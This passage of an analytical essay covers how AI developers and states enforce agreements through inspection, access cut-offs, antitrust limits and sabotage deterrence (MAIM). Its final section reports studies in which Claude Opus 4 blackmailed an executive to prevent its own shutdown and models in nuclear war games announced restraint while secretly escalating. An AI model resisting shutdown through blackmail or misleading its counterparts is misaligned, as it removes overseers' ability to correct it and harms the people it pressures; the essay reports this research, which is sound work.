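Nuclear inspection similarly separates verification from enforcement. As Baker and colleagues explain, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies whether states comply with nuclear agreements and refers apparent violations to other states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. The separation is incomplete because the agency's board consists of governments and can suspend some of a violator's benefits.

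There are practical reasons to separate inspection from enforcement. A company may give inspectors more access if they can't punish it. Inspectors may hesitate to report a violation if doing so would automatically shut a company down, or people who want a particular result may pressure them. Anyone who could both declare a violation and switch off a data centre would also have great power over the industry. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

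The drawback is that a finding may not lead to a penalty. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, and the Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. When the agency reported Iran in February 2006, the Council imposed sanctions that December. The outcome depended on what the Council's members could agree on as well as what the inspectors had found.

Hardware could combine the two jobs. Some proposals would lock AI chips so that they cannot run forbidden work, which would prevent violations without waiting for a vote. But a faulty lock could stop lawful work just as quickly, and the owner would get no hearing beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to others to decide who would run inspections, what would trigger a response, and how the parties would settle disputes about it.

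Osmund and Larkfield could sign a contract under which an investigator counts the operations, an arbitrator decides whether Osmund broke the agreement, and a deposit in escrow pays Larkfield if it did. If they arranged only the investigation, Larkfield would have a credible report but would have to find its own way to make Osmund pay for the breach.

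## Coercion: cutting off access, deterrence and sabotage

Coercion means changing a rival's choice by imposing a loss or threatening to. If Larkfield controls something Osmund needs, it could penalise Osmund for a breach without an arbitrator or money in escrow. For example, it could threaten to cut off Osmund's access to Larkfield's model unless Osmund admits an investigator. Coercion doesn't require the rival's consent, so it is available even to parties that share no contract, court or marketplace. But it favours whichever side can do more damage, and that side may be in the wrong.

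A threat to use a contractual right is usually lawful. Larkfield may warn Osmund that it will end the contract with the required notice, just as Microsoft could withhold its consent to OpenAI's restructuring until it got better terms. But Larkfield may not threaten to break the contract or hack Osmund's servers. If Osmund gave in to such a threat, it could ask a court to cancel the resulting agreement for duress.

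In *Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel* (2021), an airline lawfully cut the number of tickets it supplied to a small travel agency, then offered a new contract if the agency dropped its claims for unpaid commission. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a lawful threat can amount to duress in rare cases, but it upheld this deal. Developers that rely on a rival's model are in much the same position as the travel agency, and a court would probably not release them from a hard bargain.

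### When a threat works

For a threat to work, the target has to believe it, lose more by refusing than by yielding, and expect that yielding will end the harm. Suppose losing access would cost Osmund L, and admitting the investigator would cost it Y. Osmund thinks Larkfield will cut it off with probability p if it refuses and with probability r even if it yields. Refusing costs pL on average and yielding costs Y + rL, so Osmund should yield only if

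(p − r)L > Y.

If L is $2 million, Y is $800,000, p is 0.7 and r is 0.1, the left side is $1.2 million and Osmund yields. If Osmund comes to think Larkfield will probably find another excuse, so that r is 0.5, the left side falls to $400,000 and Osmund refuses. The threatened loss is as large and as likely as before if Osmund refuses, but giving in no longer reduces the risk enough to be worth $800,000.

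Every threat needs a matching promise not to punish a target who complies, as Thomas Schelling argued about military threats in *Arms and Influence* (1966). "One more step and I shoot" stops only someone who believes they won't be shot if they stand still. The promise can be harder to believe than the threat, because a party strong enough to punish is also strong enough to come back with new demands.

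Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which discourages a rival from doing something, from compellence, which pushes it to act or to stop something it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to back down visibly, for example by handing over its records, whereas a deterred company can pretend it never planned to act. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, or the target can stall forever.

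Carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. Larkfield would lose the $4 million a year that Osmund pays it, so Osmund may suspect a bluff. Larkfield could make its threat more believable by writing the penalty into the contract, or by letting a program suspend access whenever an agreed condition is not met. The same program could restore access once Osmund complied, which would make Larkfield's promise to do so believable too. But if the program wrongly recorded a condition as unmet, it would impose a penalty that neither company wanted.

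### Anthropic's two cut-offs in 2025

In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that makes a programming tool, for about $3 billion. Many Windsurf users wrote code with Anthropic's Claude. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, even though Windsurf wanted to keep paying for it.

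Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. He didn't accuse Windsurf of breaching its contract, so Anthropic presumably used a general right to limit or end supply, but the contract is not public.

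Windsurf got some Claude capacity through other cloud companies, stopped offering Claude to free users and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, reportedly because of a disagreement over Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Another start-up, Cognition, bought most of what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access to Claude.

It is unclear whether this was coercion, because Anthropic made no demand. Windsurf could perhaps have kept its access by calling off the sale, but nobody promised this would work. Other start-ups could still learn that if they sell themselves to one AI developer, they may lose access to another's models.

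In the second case, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025 for allegedly breaching its terms, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (1 August 2025). The terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. Anthropic's spokesman claimed that OpenAI's technical staff had broken them by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

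WIRED's account mentions no advance notice and no neutral review of what OpenAI's staff had done. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, which limited the sanction to the disputed use. Losing access seems to have had little practical effect on OpenAI, which had its own coding models and launched GPT-5 nine days later.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

The next dispute, over OpenAI's supply of models to Cursor, lasted long enough to show how a company can bargain by threatening to cut off access. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

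OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI argued that it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a breach. It gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, but refused to supply future models, including the forthcoming Astra. The proposed end date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract probably gave OpenAI 90 days to cancel.

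Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Reuters). Cursor co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the companies were talking. Within hours Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

Hart's *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* (2026) reports that Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's AI traffic at only 5%. If two-thirds of that traffic had moved to other models within Cursor, Cursor would have lost less than 2% of its total AI traffic. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) called OpenAI's leverage thin because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's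 models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

But the 5% figure probably understates the threat. Truell had reason to play down OpenAI's importance while negotiating. Traffic also doesn't measure how many customers choose Cursor because it offers every leading model, and some of them might have left if rivals had Astra and Cursor didn't. OpenAI's refusal to supply new models may have worried SpaceX more than the loss of old ones.

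The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December that keeps its models in the tool and adds Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

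OpenAI may have won without carrying out its threat, since it got new protections against the conduct it had complained about. But the protections are secret, so they may be weak, and extending access on the day of the deadline would make most targets doubt a threat. OpenAI attributed the outcome to technical progress by the two teams. TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX might want OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Clubic repeats these guesses and labels them unconfirmed. If they are right, both companies had something to lose from the cut-off and, as in ordinary bargaining, settled on terms that each preferred to it.

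Developers who used Cursor had no say and got about eleven weeks' notice, under a contract they had never seen. The Next Web points out that European rules let cloud customers switch suppliers on two months' notice, but nobody has ruled on whether those rules cover access to AI models. Even if they do, they don't protect a customer whose supplier wants to end the contract.

### Why rivals may not cut someone off together

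Anthropic's offer to Cursor shows why a single supplier has limited power over a customer. If Osmund can replace Larkfield's model for $200,000, that is the most it can lose if Larkfield cuts it off, however good the model is. If all the leading developers refused to supply Osmund, it would lose the full $2 million. A group of developers could therefore enforce a safety pledge or a ban on distillation much more effectively than one developer could.

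Competition law makes such a group refusal risky. In the United States, a company acting alone may generally choose its customers, although a monopolist has less freedom. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone falls under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a small appliance shop could sue when a larger shop next door got manufacturers to stop supplying it, even though the public could still buy the same appliances nearby. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) softened the rule, courts have automatically condemned boycotts mainly when the members have market power or control something a competitor needs. Otherwise, courts weigh the boycott's benefits against its harms. A boycott by the leading AI developers might well be condemned automatically.

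The closest precedent is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). In the 1930s, dress designers who objected to cheaper manufacturers copying their styles formed a guild and refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops and set up its own tribunals to hear appeals. The Supreme Court upheld an order to stop. It ruled that the boycott would be illegal even if copying the dresses was too, and it counted the private tribunals against the guild. Developers that jointly cut off anyone they found guilty of distillation would be doing nearly the same thing.

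A safety motive may not protect AI developers under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. Developers would have a better case if they argued that a narrow rule makes a particular product safer, but they would have to make that argument in court, which they had hoped to avoid.

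Developers have safer options. Each can write a right to suspend customers into its own contracts, receive the same evidence from an independent investigator, and decide separately. They must not agree beforehand on what they will do, and similar decisions on the same day would attract suspicion. A legislature could also permit joint sanctions, ideally only after the accused has had a hearing. Without such a law, a developer that breaks a pledge can often buy what it needs from someone else, but the ban on joint sanctions also protects a developer whose competitors have accused it falsely.

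### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

No competition authority or court can stop one state from coercing another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what states might do if a rival tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

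Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state couldn't safely let a rival's bid for dominance in AI go ahead, because the rival might gain overwhelming military power or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and because each state expects this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the major powers.

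The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the project. It could then interfere covertly, for instance by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, then bomb the building, or threaten retaliation unrelated to AI. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the steps to each other in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that no one is making a bid for dominance.

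The comparison with nuclear weapons is partly misleading because nuclear deterrence works by punishment (a state that attacks can expect to lose its own cities), whereas MAIM works mainly by denial (the state loses only its project). Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a state and an attempt costs 20. If rivals notice 90% of attempts and their sabotage works 80% of the time, they stop 72%. An attempt then has a 28% chance of success and is worth 28 − 20 = 8 on average, so the state still tries. To deter it, rivals would have to stop more than 80% of attempts, or impose an extra loss of more than about 11 whenever they stopped one. Sabotage may therefore delay projects without deterring states from starting them.

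**Detection.** In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may not detect a bid for superintelligence in time. Satellites can show a large data centre but not a better algorithm. False alarms are also dangerous, because acting on one would mean attacking a lawful project. If secret bids are rare, many alarms will be false, as with accusations of copying a model.

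Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies have many ways in, since a large project employs thousands of people and depends on phones, laptops and messaging systems that a foreign agency can hack. This argument is persuasive for today's companies, which were not built to keep secrets from governments, but less so for a military project whose owner expects to be a target.

**Red lines.** A deterrent threat has to make clear what would trigger it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that "a bid for superintelligence" is too vague and that once the bid is obvious, it may be too late to stop. He recommends earlier and clearer limits. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that the line could be AI research that runs without people and keeps improving itself, that states can clarify a line by talking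 to each other, and that nuclear powers lived with vague lines. But companies automate research gradually, so two states could agree on that line and still disagree about whether a project had crossed it. To settle the disagreement, they would need the kind of investigator that rival developers lack.

**Escalation.** If one state blows up another's data centre, the victim may retaliate, and it can't be sure that the attack will stop there. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argue that MAIM could make conflict more likely, because it would give states reasons to attack early. This resembles Powell's account of wars that start because one side expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the early steps are quiet and limited, and that a state would prefer them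 to losing everything. That explains why a state might start with hacking rather than a missile strike, but not why the victim would accept being hacked, particularly if it blames the wrong country.

A state could hide its chips underground or spread a training run across sites too small for satellites to find. The usual reply is that a serious bid needs far more computing power than a small site can provide, and that coordinating many sites gives spies more people and traffic to watch. Better algorithms weaken that reply every year by reducing the computing power needed. Sabotage also leaves the project's knowledge intact, so its owner can try again somewhere better protected.

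Perhaps the most serious gap in MAIM is the lack of assurance for states that hold back. A state has to believe not only that rivals will attack if it races, but also that they won't if it doesn't. A rival that can spoil a dangerous training run can also spoil an ordinary one for commercial advantage, and covert sabotage often looks like bad luck. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the alternatives are worse, since a race with no deterrence risks the same disaster and states may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone names it. These arguments are a reason to prepare rules for sabotage, but they don't show that the result would be stable.

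### Simulated threats by language models

Researchers have tested whether language models make threats and how they respond to them. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model managing email for an invented company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Some of its messages met Schelling's requirement exactly, since the model offered to keep the affair secret if he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rate can't be used to predict how often this would happen in a real office. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, almost never attempted blackmail, but it also often recognised when it was being tested.

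*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied threats between models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, with six games for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

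| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes, and only 18% of the time after tactical strikes or worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

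Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear weapons than its opponents, but it regularly signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, so they didn't believe its threats and took advantage of it. With a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and beat opponents who had learned to dismiss it. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation, 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. A rival that noticed this would have little reason to believe Claude's promise to stop.

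The rules of the game explain part of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, so a side that backed down lost ground and got no peace in return. By the inequality above, with r almost as high as p, refusing to yield was often sensible. Random accidents also pushed some nuclear-level actions further up the scale. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents after it had chosen something less extreme, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. The deadlines came with different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so we can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise rates, and newer models have since replaced all three.

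A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less support for using nuclear weapons. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All of Payne's games involved nuclear signalling, but the results differ partly because that figure counts whole games, while the benchmark counts individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice independently had a 15% chance of being nuclear, more than 99% of games would include at least one nuclear choice.

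Differences in counting don't fully explain the gap, though. In the larger study, no model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers. At that rate, about 46% of 16-turn games would include a nuclear strike, but 95% of Payne's games did. Repeated provocation, or rules that reward it, probably account for much of the difference.

The larger study also gives a reason to distrust any single run. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test that gave nine models the same fictional crisis and history and changed only the language. As Jensen and colleagues summarise the result, some models recommended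 a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A government or company can't infer from such tests that a model has a fixed character, let alone that a human leader would act the same way.

Most disputes between developers resemble a strong partner pressing a weaker one more than they resemble a nuclear crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated this kind of pressure using the American attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Eight models played six parties, including Greenland, in about 3,600 games. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion, and the United States acquired the island peacefully in only 1.9% of the games that counted. When prompts in English emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell almost to its normal level.

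Adl and Williams ran out of money before completing their design, and their comparisons between languages are only exploratory. The effect of the wording is still useful to a principal whose agent must respond to threats. Instructing the agent to consider each side's rights may make it less likely to retaliate, but doesn't protect it against an opponent whose principal has told it to keep pushing.
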